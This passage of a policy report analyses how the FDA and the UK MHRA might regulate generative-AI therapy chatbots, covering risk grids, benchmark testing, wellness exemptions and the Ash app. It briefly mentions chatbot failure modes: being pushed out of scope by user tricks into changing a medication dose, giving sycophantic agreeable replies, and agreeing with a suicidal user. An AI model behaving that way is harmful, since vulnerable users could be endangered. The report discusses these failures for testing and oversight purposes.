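- taking action while a clinician supervises
- taking action autonomously, such as prescribing a drug

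The other scale measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A suggestion to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash scores low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a hospital visit scores high. The riskier the combination of the two scores, the more evidence the FDA might expect.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes how the agency would judge directiveness. Advice becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA would also consider where a conversation is likely to lead, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. Functions for patients might score higher on the consequences scale because patients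 often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

An app that turns a patient's weekly questionnaire answers into a chart for their psychiatrist belongs at the low-risk end of the grid, though this placement is illustrative and not the FDA's. The app directs no one to do anything, and the psychiatrist can look at the original answers and talk to the patient, so an error would probably have limited or moderate consequences.

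Suppose a chatbot treats depression without a clinician, and a user writes that their family would be better off without them. The chatbot can continue the session's exercise or urge the user to call a crisis line. Either choice guides what the user does next, and the wrong one could lead to the user's death. This function belongs near the top of the consequences scale, and at least at "directing action" on the other scale.

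An ordinary moment of therapy is harder to place on the scale. If the chatbot asks "What would you say to a friend who thought that?", the question might seem like harmless information because it gives no instruction. But it could equally count as autonomous action, because the company offers the conversation as a treatment and no clinician is present. Autonomous action seems the better classification because it reflects what the company is selling. Unless the FDA says so clearly, two companies with similar chatbots could reasonably choose opposite ends of the scale.

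#### Ten things to test

The FDA is considering an approach to testing "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Medical boards can't test trainee doctors on every possible case, so they test a range of skills and then supervise trainees in practice. The FDA would do something similar with devices. Companies would test the finished product, with its instructions and safety filters in place, because the underlying model may behave quite differently on its own.

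The first stage, benchmarking, involves running many test conversations without patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a company would use those that suit its product. The right-hand column gives examples.

| Element | What testers would look for | How it might come up in a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm | A user hints at suicide over several messages without using the word |
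| Staying within scope | Resistance to tricks, emotional pressure and gradual drift, without refusing too much | A user asks the chatbot to play a doctor and change their lithium dose |
| Handling uncertainty | Admitting doubt and deferring to clinicians | A user asks whether their mood swings mean they have bipolar disorder |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines and reasons to avoid a treatment | The chatbot has to choose an exercise for someone with recent trauma |
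| Gathering information | Good follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion | A user reports low mood but has not mentioned heavy drinking |
| Working with numbers | Correct calculations and attention to implausible values | The chatbot adds up a depression questionnaire |
| Communication | Clear, empathetic language that does not coerce | A user wants to skip a distressing exercise |
| Reliability | Consistent answers to reworded, repeated or very long inputs | The same disclosure comes in the first message and the three-hundredth |
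| Performance across groups | Similar quality across dialects, accents and reading levels | An older man describes despair only as tiredness and aches |
| Safe use of tools | Careful planning, with a person's approval before irreversible steps | The chatbot can cancel a clinic appointment |

These tests would cover missed crises and dangerous advice, which the rule for behavioural therapy apps leaves out. Counting excessive alarm as an error is also wise, because people would soon stop telling a chatbot anything if it sent everyone who mentioned sadness to a crisis line, even though it would never miss an emergency.

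The results will be more convincing if the company runs more conversations. If a chatbot catches all of 300 simulated crises, it might still miss up to about 1% of similar ones. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss. Human experts would need a long time to grade that many conversations, and the FDA is open to having a language model grade them, provided that it is independent of both the company and the developer of the chatbot's underlying model. Even an independent model could share the chatbot's weaknesses, such as a bias toward agreeable replies, so human experts would still need to check a sample of its grades.

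The comparison with doctors is also limited because language models are less predictable than people. An exam can test a sample of a person's knowledge because someone who answers hard questions well can usually answer easy ones. Anthony Becker, the military psychiatrist, told the 2025 meeting that language models had beaten doctors on licensing exams but failed to recognise questions that were impossible to answer. The FDA's element on uncertainty would test for that weakness directly, and a high average score on the other elements should not make up for failing it.

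#### Confirming the results with patients

Good benchmark scores may not carry over to real patients, so the FDA proposes a second stage that it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, from the least to the most demanding:

- running the device on records of real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which it runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its outputs
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
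- having clinicians judge its performance on real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients over time and may be a randomised trial

A company would not always need a prospective study, which makes sense for some functions. For example, old messages are a good test of software that only has to decide whether a message signals a crisis, because the software's output does not change the right answer.

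Therapy is different, because each message from a patient depends partly on the last reply. An old transcript contains the patient's responses to a human therapist, so it doesn't show how the same patient would have answered the chatbot. Shadow deployment has the same problem after the first reply. Actors can hold a full conversation with the chatbot, but they can't show whether it relieves depression, because they aren't depressed. The lighter methods could help to show that a therapy chatbot is safe, but a company that claims to treat depression would still need a prospective study, preferably a randomised one, to show that patients get better.

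The FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician" when there is no single correct answer. In 2025, Jacobson likewise proposed human performance as the standard, comparing chatbots with self-driving cars. Human therapists also make mistakes, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection only from software. But a median therapist is hard to define, because good therapists often disagree about what to say next.

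### Less proof before sale, more checking after it

The paper's most consequential idea may be that the FDA could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if a company monitored its device closely after launch. The company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and recognises that those systems would need testing too.

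Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of the product in one group of people, and can bankrupt a small company before it has made any money. Monitoring continues while the product is on sale and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells monitoring and regulatory services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about changing models is sound.

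Abrams had taken the opposite view at the 2025 meeting. He argued that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later, and that companies should have to analyse how their models might drift as a condition of authorisation. Monitoring also finds many failures only after a patient has encountered them, and by then a suicidal patient may have died.

The case for accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward is stronger for safety than for effectiveness. Reviewers can read a sample of conversations to see whether a chatbot missed a crisis, without waiting for users to report it. They would find it much harder to tell whether the therapy works, because many people with depression improve with time, and in ordinary use there is no comparison group to show how they would have done without the chatbot. If the FDA accepts less evidence of benefit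 before sale, monitoring alone is unlikely to provide the missing evidence later.

### When the model changes

The FDA already has a tool for planned updates, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. The agency first accepted such plans around 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington.

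These plans suit changes that a company can foresee, such as retraining a scan-reading program on more images. Generative products are harder to plan for because their makers may change the model, its instructions, the documents it draws on or its safety filters. Hall Render notes that companies may struggle to specify all these changes in advance.

In its paper, the FDA suggests that after an update, the company rerun the original benchmark tests and compare the results with the original ones. A plan for a therapy chatbot might let the company adopt a new version of the model only if it catches at least as many simulated crises as the old one and gives dangerous replies no more often. Innolitics had earlier proposed running tests every night to detect whether a supplier had changed its model without notice.

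This would solve much of the problem that makes clearance unattractive to AI companies, but updates could make a chatbot less effective. If a company shows in a trial that its chatbot reduces depression and then replaces the model, the new version may pass every safety test and still be a worse therapist, perhaps because it reassures people more readily and challenges them less. Arean told the 2025 meeting that any new therapeutic strategy that emerges should go through a separate trial. A workable compromise might be to let companies make updates based on benchmarks for a limited time, and then require new evidence of benefit.

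The FDA also proposes a voluntary file on foundation models, the general-purpose models that many such products depend on. A developer such as OpenAI or Google could give the agency confidential information about a model's training data, known failures and safety features, and commit to announcing updates. With the developer's permission, a therapy chatbot company could refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the chatbot company would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

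This could help small companies, which often know little about how their supplier built the model. But it is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. Requests from paying customers may be the most realistic incentive, because a supplier that files could attract medical companies that would otherwise go to a competitor.

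### The comments, and what comes next

The deadline for comments was 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the comments came from patients and care providers as well as device companies.

Businesses mostly wanted predictable rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-scale grid in principle but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. The Chamber wants the grid to guide how much evidence a company collects, not to decide a product's device class or route to market. Covington had pointed out that the FDA does not explain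 how the grid relates to the existing classes.

The Chamber also objects to treating functions for patients as riskier by default. It argues that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that recommends changing a medicine today. That is true, but in mental health there may be no future appointment. The patient in the FDA's hypothetical example was not in therapy, and if no clinician will see the output, only the patient can notice a mistake.

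Another dispute is about the word "competency". The Chamber would prefer tests of specific tasks, because a broad claim of competence might suggest that a device has human-like abilities. The FDA's ten elements already consist largely of such tasks, so the disagreement is partly about labels. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. If the FDA examined a chatbot as though it were a clinician, it would blur the line between device law and the states' licensing of professionals.

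Groups representing care providers want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for whether these devices are safe and work well, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily told the 2025 meeting that liability usually falls on those who deploy such tools, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. Making developers more responsible seems fair for a therapy chatbot, since a prescriber cannot inspect the model or read every conversation. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, has called more generally for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

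After the 2025 meeting, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) at the institute Data & Society argued in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that people's everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of "intended use". The FDA's testing proposals would not apply to a wellness app that people use as therapy unless the agency first decided that the app was a device.

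A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency plans to use the comments to develop future guidance. That could take years. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through its decisions on individual products, as it did with change control plans. If it does so again, the first company to submit a therapy chatbot for review will have unusual influence over what later applicants must prove.

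## The FDA's exemptions for wellness and low-risk software

Makers of mental health apps can avoid FDA review in three ways. Congress wrote one exemption into the statute, and the FDA created the other two as policies, which it can change.

| Exemption | What it covers | Legal status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy-lifestyle exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(B) | Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease | Not a device | An app that plays music to "manage stress" |
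| General wellness policy, revised 6 January 2026 | Low-risk products for general health, including some that mention a chronic disease | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not intend to check | A sleep and exercise tracker that "may help living well with anxiety" |
| Enforcement discretion for low-risk device software | Software with a medical purpose that the FDA considers low risk | A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules | A "skill of the day" for people with a psychiatric diagnosis |

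### The exclusion Congress wrote

Congress added section 520(o)(1)(B) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. It exempts software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to any disease, regardless of the risk the software poses.

The FDA can reverse the exclusion for some kinds of software if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish that finding with a proposed order, take comments for at least 30 days and then issue a final order. *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, calls this the "claw back" provision. The statute, as published by govinfo, limits the power to three of the five exclusions: those for patient records, transferring or displaying test and device data,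 and clinical decision support. Wellness software is not on the list, so the FDA could not use this power against a wellness chatbot even if it had evidence of serious harm.

Congress preserved the FDA's authority over software that meets the criteria for Class III, which include a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The agency could also argue that a dangerous chatbot meets these criteria, but the chatbot's maker could reply that a product has to be a device before it can have a device class.

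The more practical argument is that the exclusion never applied. Software qualifies only if its intended use is unrelated to disease, and a product's design can count against it. The FDA made a similar argument in a July 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband. WHOOP presented its blood pressure feature as a wellness tool, but the FDA considered it a device because estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a chatbot that only talks, because people discuss their feelings for many reasons unrelated to illness.

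Some products combine excluded and regulated functions. If a company added a stress-relief chatbot to an authorised insomnia treatment, the FDA could not regulate the chatbot as a device, but it could assess how the chatbot affected the treatment's safety and effectiveness.

The FDA must also report every two years on the risks and benefits of the software Congress excluded, though it has little power to act on what it finds about wellness software. An FDA notice announced the December 2024 report, which covered all five exclusions. In July 2026, the agency asked for evidence for the next report, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). The request covered procedures for escalating problems and overreliance on software, both of which matter for chatbots.

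### Three claims under the wellness policy

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out the agency's policy on low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are devices or, if they are, whether they meet the requirements for devices. Those requirements include registration, labelling, quality systems and injury reporting. Makers therefore classify their own products, usually without a ruling from the agency. The FDA adds that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

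The policy ends with three questions for makers, A1 to A3. Suppose a company claims only that its app helps users "manage stress". Under A1, the company checks whether its claims concern general health and don't refer to a disease. Stress management is on the FDA's list of acceptable subjects, along with sleep, self-esteem and mental acuity, so the company skips A2 and goes to the risk test in A3. If the app is low risk, the policy probably covers it. An app like this would usually qualify for the statutory exclusion too.

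Next, suppose the company claims that its app tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". The FDA gives this as an example of an acceptable claim. The claim fails A1 because it mentions a condition, so the company moves to A2. There, it must show through peer-reviewed research or statements from professional bodies that the link between the lifestyle choice and the condition is generally accepted. It must also word the claim as "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the condition. If it meets both requirements, it goes on to A3.

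A claim that the app "helps treat an anxiety disorder" meets neither A1 nor A2, so the policy does not apply even if the app is low-risk.

Under the FDA's online guide for developers, *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle?*, the stress app is "likely not a device", while the anxiety tracker is likely to be under enforcement discretion. The FDA could withdraw that discretion and regulate the tracker, but Congress would have to change the law before the agency could regulate the stress app.

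Therapy chatbots don't fit easily into these categories. The nearest example in the policy is software that coaches breathing and relaxation, which "may help living well with migraine headaches". A chatbot that taught breathing exercises could probably make a similar claim about anxiety. That claim would be harder to justify for one that helps users challenge anxious thoughts, because that is a therapy technique and not much like sleeping well or exercising. The FDA's position depends on the difference between an app that helps people live well with anxiety and one that helps treat it, but many anxious people browsing an app store would see little difference between the two.

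### Can a conversation be risky enough?

A product fails the FDA's risk test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves an "intervention or technology" that may pose a safety risk to people unless specific regulatory controls apply, "such as risks from lasers or radiation exposure". The agency's examples of products that fail could all cause physical injury: sunlamps, implants, skin lasers, an electrical stimulator sold to improve memory, and a fitness product that draws blood.

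There is a good argument that a therapy chatbot fails too. Psychologists routinely call talking therapy an intervention. In the blood-testing example, the FDA treats the blood draw itself as the intervention, so the word covers what happens to the user as well as the equipment. The memory stimulator fails even though its maker makes no medical claims, which shows that avoiding such claims does not exempt a product that uses a risky method. The FDA has also recognised that therapy software can be hazardous. At the November 2025 meeting, the agency's Pamela Scott listed missed crises, misinterpreted symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content among the dangers of generative products, according to the FDA minutes.

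On the other side, lawyers often read a general term in light of the examples that follow it, and lasers and radiation are very different from bad advice. Question A3 and the online guide also don't use the word "intervention", only "technology". In another example, the FDA accepts that a workout tracker could give inaccurate readings but still treats it as low risk because its maker makes no disease claims. A company could argue that a poor suggestion from a stress app is the same kind of error. If ordinary conversation counted as a risky intervention, it would also be hard to explain why a recorded self-help course did not.

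The first argument seems stronger for chatbots that compose their own replies, which might agree with a suicidal user that life is not worth living. But the FDA did not mention chatbots when it revised its policy, two months after its advisers had discussed these dangers at length, so it is not unreasonable for a company to rely on the narrower reading.

The FDA also tells makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type. It regulates computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders with special controls, and a chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural techniques does much the same thing. Special controls can keep a product out of the low-risk category even when the FDA does not require a 510(k) submission, as is the case for external devices for erectile rigidity.

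However, the behavioural therapy type covers only prescription products that supplement a clinician's care, so it excludes a stress app that anyone can download. If using the same techniques made two products the same type, Big Health's wellness versions of Sleepio and Daylight would presumably fail the risk test.

If the FDA decided that therapeutic conversation is not low risk, the effect would be limited, because the risk test is in the agency's policy and not in the statute. Chatbots that are legally devices, such as those marketed as helping people live with depression, would lose the policy's protection. A chatbot that its maker genuinely intends only for everyday stress would still be outside the definition of a device, whatever its risks.

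### A stricter test for software with a medical purpose

One of the FDA's examples is software that helps people with a psychiatric diagnosis keep up their coping skills by offering a "skill of the day", a behavioural technique they can open when they feel more anxious. Another is an app that gives people recovering from addiction educational information, reminders or motivational guidance. The FDA accepts that both may be devices, but it does not currently enforce the device requirements for them because it considers the risk low.

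The FDA intends to regulate this kind of software when a product's failure to work as intended could endanger a patient. This test suits chatbots much better than one built around lasers and implants. A patient could die if a chatbot misunderstands a message about suicide, but would only miss an exercise if the "skill of the day" failed to load.

So a chatbot would probably do worse under this test than under the wellness policy, and that gives companies a reason to avoid admitting a medical purpose. A developer that openly designs a chatbot for people with depression has to consider what happens when it fails, while a competitor that describes a similar chatbot as help with stress may not have to.

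### The new list of disqualifying features

The main changes in January 2026 concerned sensors. The FDA now accepts that a product can estimate blood pressure or blood glucose for wellness purposes under certain conditions. *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says the revision was not a "sea change". *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm AGG, notes that all three new examples are wearables.

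After the passage on sensors, the FDA lists features that disqualify a product from the wellness category. They can appear in its labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality:

- references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds
- alerts or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action
- guidance on treatment that is meant to direct medical management
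- claims of clinical accuracy or "medical grade" quality, or claims that the product can replace an authorised device
- statements that the product is for diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease

The FDA does not make clear whether this list applies only to sensors. It uses the general word "products", and AGG describes the list as covering "products with clinical features". But the ban on mentioning a disease, read literally, would rule out the FDA's own example of an app that may help people live well with anxiety. The list, or at least its first item, therefore makes more sense if it applies only to sensor products.

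If the list applied to chatbots, almost any that ran on a language model would struggle to comply. A user can bring up bipolar disorder at any time, and the chatbot would break the rule by using the term in its reply. The ban on prompting clinical action could also discourage makers from adding safety features, because urging someone to go to an emergency department arguably prompts specific clinical action. The FDA allows a notice that seeing a professional "may be helpful" if it names no disease, but that is weak advice for someone in immediate danger. The agency would need to make an exception for crisis messages before applying the list to chatbots.

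### Ash, a wellness app "designed for therapy"

Slingshot AI launched Ash in the US in July 2025 as a free app. In its announcement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025), the company offered "deeply personalized mental health support to anyone with a phone". It had raised $93 million and tested the app with 50,000 people.

Four months later, Slingshot described Ash in slides for the FDA's advisers as a "consumer wellbeing app" for "daily struggles like stress, relationships, and more". The slides also included a notice from Ash's website that the app is not designed to "treat, track or diagnose disorders". The App Store listing limits Ash to adults, warns that it "sometimes makes things up", and tells people in crisis to seek help elsewhere.

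Based on the wording in the slides, Ash has a good case for passing A1. The launch announcement weakens that case, because most people understand therapy as treatment. Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health writes that Slingshot trained Ash across several schools of therapy, including cognitive behavioural and psychodynamic therapy (2026 slides). This training does not prove that Ash is meant to treat illness, since a coach can use the same techniques with healthy people. But together with the phrase "designed for therapy", it would give the FDA some evidence if it wanted to challenge Ash's wellness status.

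Slingshot's research raises a similar problem. Companies should measure whether their products affect depression, but one that advertises the result comes close to claiming that its product is a treatment. Slingshot studied 300 users with researchers from New York University and reported improvements in anxiety and depression symptoms and in loneliness, according to a STAT report quoted by ClearHealthCosts (2026). The slides for the FDA's advisers mention only the social benefits: over ten weeks, 72% of users became less lonely and 75% felt more connected. The slides give no figures for people who did not use Ash, so they don't show how much of the change was due to the app. Aguilar (2025) wrote in *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* that makers of such chatbots still had to convince critics that their products were safe and effective.

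Slingshot's Thomas Hull, who defended the existing wellness rules at the advisory meeting, argued that the remaining risk is low and that the benefits of access outweigh it. His slides listed safeguards beyond disclaimers. Ash is supposed to discourage endless conversations, encourage time with other people, switch to a safer mode when a message suggests high risk, and direct users to crisis services.

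The slides also compared Ash's replies with those of an unnamed AI "not designed for wellbeing". In one example, a user who has just lost their job and partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The other AI expresses sympathy and then names the building and its height. Ash asks about thoughts of self-harm and offers to share resources. In a second example, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) worries about whether they can wash their hands on a trip. The other AI suggests packing sanitiser and mapping out rest stops, which might reinforce the compulsion, while Ash first asks how the user has handled travel before.

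Slingshot chose these examples, so they do not measure how often Ash gets such conversations right. Ash's replies are better because they reflect clinical knowledge about suicide and OCD, and the company included them because it expects people with serious problems to use the app. The examples still show why the wellness label is awkward, since a wellness chatbot looks more like a treatment product as it gets better at responding to these people.

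When Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, Slingshot blocked new users there from Ash and showed them a message urging them to complain to their legislators about "misguided legislation", Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026, the company withdrew Ash from the UK, where it had launched in July 2025. Its chief executive told users there was no "clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours", according to Coder. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*, contrasted the "healthy debate" in the US over which apps need FDA review with the "little wiggle room" for wellness claims in the UK.

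Moen found that by late September 2026 the FDA had issued no public guidance in response to the advisory meeting. Ash therefore still depends on the wellness rules that Hull defended.

### How wellness apps handle people in crisis

Makers of wellness apps differ in how much responsibility they accept for users in danger. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs Earkick, told Fortune that users can set up a "panic button" to call someone they trust, and that the chatbot will nudge them towards a therapist if their mental health worsens. But she said Earkick was never meant to prevent suicide and would not call the police if someone disclosed thoughts of self-harm. Chase Chick of Gray Sky AI told the FDA's advisers that a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation on its app suggests abuse or a risk of harm. The FDA's wellness policy does not require either approach.

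Independent ratings suggest that the quality of mental health apps varies just as much. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that assesses technology for families, examined three of them in May 2026. It rated the overall risk as "minimal" for Sonar, "low" for Alongside and "unacceptable" for the consumer version of Wysa. Wysa also received the worst rating, "unacceptable", for keeping children and teenagers safe, and a "high" risk rating for effectiveness. The app has more than 6 million users. Its terms of service allow users aged 13 and over, but its App Store age rating is 9+. Common Sense Media did not assess the separate product that Wysa offers young people through schools and health boards.

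These are one organisation's judgements about three products, and they focus on young users, so they can't show how common poor safeguards are. Nobody else is well placed to find out, because the FDA does not expect makers of exempt products to register or report injuries. It therefore has no count of the chatbots on sale or of the people they may have harmed.

### Loophole or lifeline

Critics argue that the exemptions let companies offer therapy without calling it therapy. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research and Sneha Dave of Generation Patient both made this point to the FDA's advisers. Dave wanted the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many young people with chronic conditions use them for mental health support. Andy Molnar, who works in digital health policy, added that confusion with unregulated wellness apps holds back the use of proven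 digital treatments. A company that pays for a controlled trial has to compete with apps that make more modest claims and don't run one.

Supporters of the exemptions reply that many users would otherwise have no help, and that few companies could afford a trial for every app that helps with stress. The FDA's current leaders are sympathetic to this argument. Coder quotes its commissioner, Martin Makary, as saying in January 2026 that the agency needs to "get out of the way as a regulator".

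*Generic AI or Nothing* reports a survey of 393 adults who had used Ash in the 90 days before it withdrew from the UK. After the withdrawal, general-purpose AI became the main source of support for 27%, while 13% relied mainly on professional care and 26% had no support. Six in ten said their access to support had got worse. Among the 157 who used general-purpose AI for their mental health, 78% gave instant access as a reason and 74% gave cost.

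Coder credits these figures to Slingshot, which has an obvious interest in them. Still, it is plausible that most users did not move to a therapist, since cost and waiting times would not have changed. If regulators remove a chatbot with some safeguards and its users switch to one with fewer, the rules could make those people less safe. But the survey does not show that Ash had been helping its users, or that they got worse without it. An app that makes people feel supported can also delay treatment they need, and a survey of its former users might not detect that.

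The access argument is therefore a strong reason not to require a full clinical trial for every wellness chatbot, but a poor reason to exempt their makers from reporting serious injuries. Reporting would cost much less than a trial and would help show whether the risk is low. The FDA could start enforcing that duty for chatbots that are legally devices by revising its own policy. For chatbots sold only for everyday stress, Congress would have to change the statute first.

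## The UK regulator's test for mental health software

Calling an app a wellbeing product is much less likely to exempt it from medical device rules in the UK than in the United States. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), may consider an app a medical device because of who is likely to use it, even if the maker never names an illness. But the rules in Great Britain put many of these devices in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products, so a therapy chatbot can legally be a medical device without anyone outside the company having checked it.

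The test comes from the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance first issued in February 2025 and last revised in July 2026. The MHRA worked on it with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, and the health charity Wellcome funded the work. Makers have to determine whether their product has a medical purpose and whether its software does enough to count as more than a digital book or a messaging service. If both are true, the product is probably a medical device.

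### Is there a medical purpose?

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task and targets a clinical condition or symptom. The MHRA defines clinical tasks broadly. Treatment includes digital CBT, self-guided therapy and an "AI therapist"; diagnosis includes symptom checkers and triage; and monitoring includes tracking a user's progress. Teaching people about mental health can also count as treatment or prevention. Most therapy chatbots do at least one of these things, so it is usually harder to decide whether they target a clinical condition or symptom.

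An app can qualify even if its maker doesn't name a condition. An app for "low mood" qualifies if the maker implies that its users could include people with diagnosable depression. The same applies to an app for worrying if the maker implies that users could include people with an anxiety disorder. The MHRA looks for these implications in labels, instructions, advertisements and social media posts. Other evidence it considers includes an NHS service using or recommending the app, or the app including a clinical questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 and letting people continue whatever their score.

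In the guidance's examples, a few words can determine whether a product has a medical purpose. A product that "supports treatment of poor sleep" has no medical purpose if it is only for sleep problems too mild to diagnose and nothing else about it suggests one. It does have a medical purpose if the maker adds that the poor sleep may be part of insomnia disorder or major depression. So does a sleep app that claims to prevent depression, and so does a product that "reduces stress for those with epilepsy", because its users have a diagnosed illness. By this reasoning, the claim that an app "may help living well with anxiety", which the FDA accepts for wellness products, would probably give the app a medical purpose in Britain.

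In another example, the maker's website says an app improves wellbeing, but its social media posts suggest that the app reduces the risk of depression, or doctors regularly recommend it to patients with moderate depression. The MHRA says the maker can either treat the app as a medical device or remove the claims and ensure that health professionals are not recommending it. The second option may be difficult because the maker has little control over what GPs tell their patients.

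The guidance adds that checks can cover what typical users understand a product to be for and how people use it. A disclaimer that most users ignore may therefore not help a company much. This makes it harder to profit from treating ill people while claiming to serve only healthy ones.

It also creates a problem for companies that want to stay on the wellbeing side. Any popular app for low mood will have some users with depression, and the company usually can't tell who they are. It could ask everyone to complete the PHQ-9 and turn away people with high scores, but then it would be screening, which the MHRA lists as a clinical task. The people it turned away would also be those who most needed help.

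### Does the software do enough?

The MHRA answers the second question by dividing a product into functions. A function is too simple to be a medical device if it only stores information, passes it on without prioritising it, shows fixed content on request, or does a calculation that the user can easily check. It is complex enough if it gives interactive or personalised responses, does calculations that the user can't easily check, or uses AI. The guidance covers 29 functions, many of them in both simple and complex versions.

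| Function | Too simple to be a device | Complex enough, if the purpose is medical |
|---|---|---|
| Signing up | A fixed form asks for a name and date of birth | A generative AI chatbot asks for them, along with symptoms |
| Learning about mental health | The user picks from ten fixed modules | The user writes a distressing thought on a leaf and watches it float down a river |
| Coaching | The app passes messages to a human coach | An algorithm tells the coach which users are at high risk |
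| Tracking symptoms | A graph shows PHQ-9 scores that the user can check | The app flags scores that are unusually far above the average |
| Suggesting exercises | The app suggests a sleep module because the user reported sleeping badly | The app chooses exercises using complex calculations on smartwatch data |

A maker can use the exception for easy calculations only if it runs studies showing that typical users can spot a wrong score without even a calculator. The maker must also use the British certification mark, UKCA. The exception isn't available to makers using the EU's CE mark, although Great Britain currently accepts that mark too.

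AI chatbots pass the second test, because the MHRA lists an "AI coach / companion / therapist" that replies to users' messages as a complex function. A scripted chatbot would probably also pass, because it adapts its replies to what the user writes. A companion chatbot with no medical purpose would not be a device, however complex its software.

Language models therefore don't get a separate test, but they make a product's purpose harder to determine. The MHRA warns in *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), its report on lessons from the AI Airlock testing programme, that the behaviour of these systems can change significantly without any deliberate design change. Without guardrails, they may go beyond their intended purpose. For example, a chatbot sold to improve sleep habits might start giving therapy for depression just because a user asked.

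The second question excludes some products that claim to treat illness. A set of fixed CBT lessons for major depression has a medical purpose but is not a device, because it works like a book. This is reasonable, since nobody regulates the printed version that way. But complexity is only a rough guide to risk. A badly written fixed lesson could discourage someone from seeking care, while an animated leaf is unlikely to hurt anyone.

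Many products combine simple and complex functions. The maker can treat each qualifying module as its own device, or treat the whole product as one device. Either way, it needs evidence that the combination is safe and works as intended. For example, a company whose app includes a chatbot and a library of articles could leave the library outside the device rules, but it would still need to show that the two work together safely and as intended.

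### Ash under the British test

Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash easily meets the functionality requirement of the UK test because it runs on a language model. It also performs a clinical task, since the company launched it as an AI "designed for therapy".

The dispute would be over whether Ash targets a clinical condition. Slingshot's disclaimers give it a good case under the FDA's wellness policy, but they would count for less in Britain, because the MHRA could weigh them against the company's offer of support to anyone with a phone and its published results on depression and anxiety. The offer and the results together suggest a product for people whose symptoms may be diagnosable, so Ash probably had a medical purpose in Britain. The MHRA might have decided otherwise if Slingshot had aimed its British marketing more narrowly.

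The UK had a clear regulatory pathway for Ash, but it required Slingshot to accept that Ash was a medical device. When Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK, it complained that there was no clear pathway. The guidance has no middle category for a chatbot that ill people use but whose maker does not want to claim it treats them. That may push some companies to test their products and others to leave the UK.

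### Why an AI therapist can be in the lowest class

A medical device's class determines who checks it. The MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* (2025), a web summary of the guidance, explains that makers can certify class I devices themselves. An approved body or notified body must assess anything in class IIa or above. Makers in every class must register their devices with the MHRA and meet the legal requirements for safety and performance.

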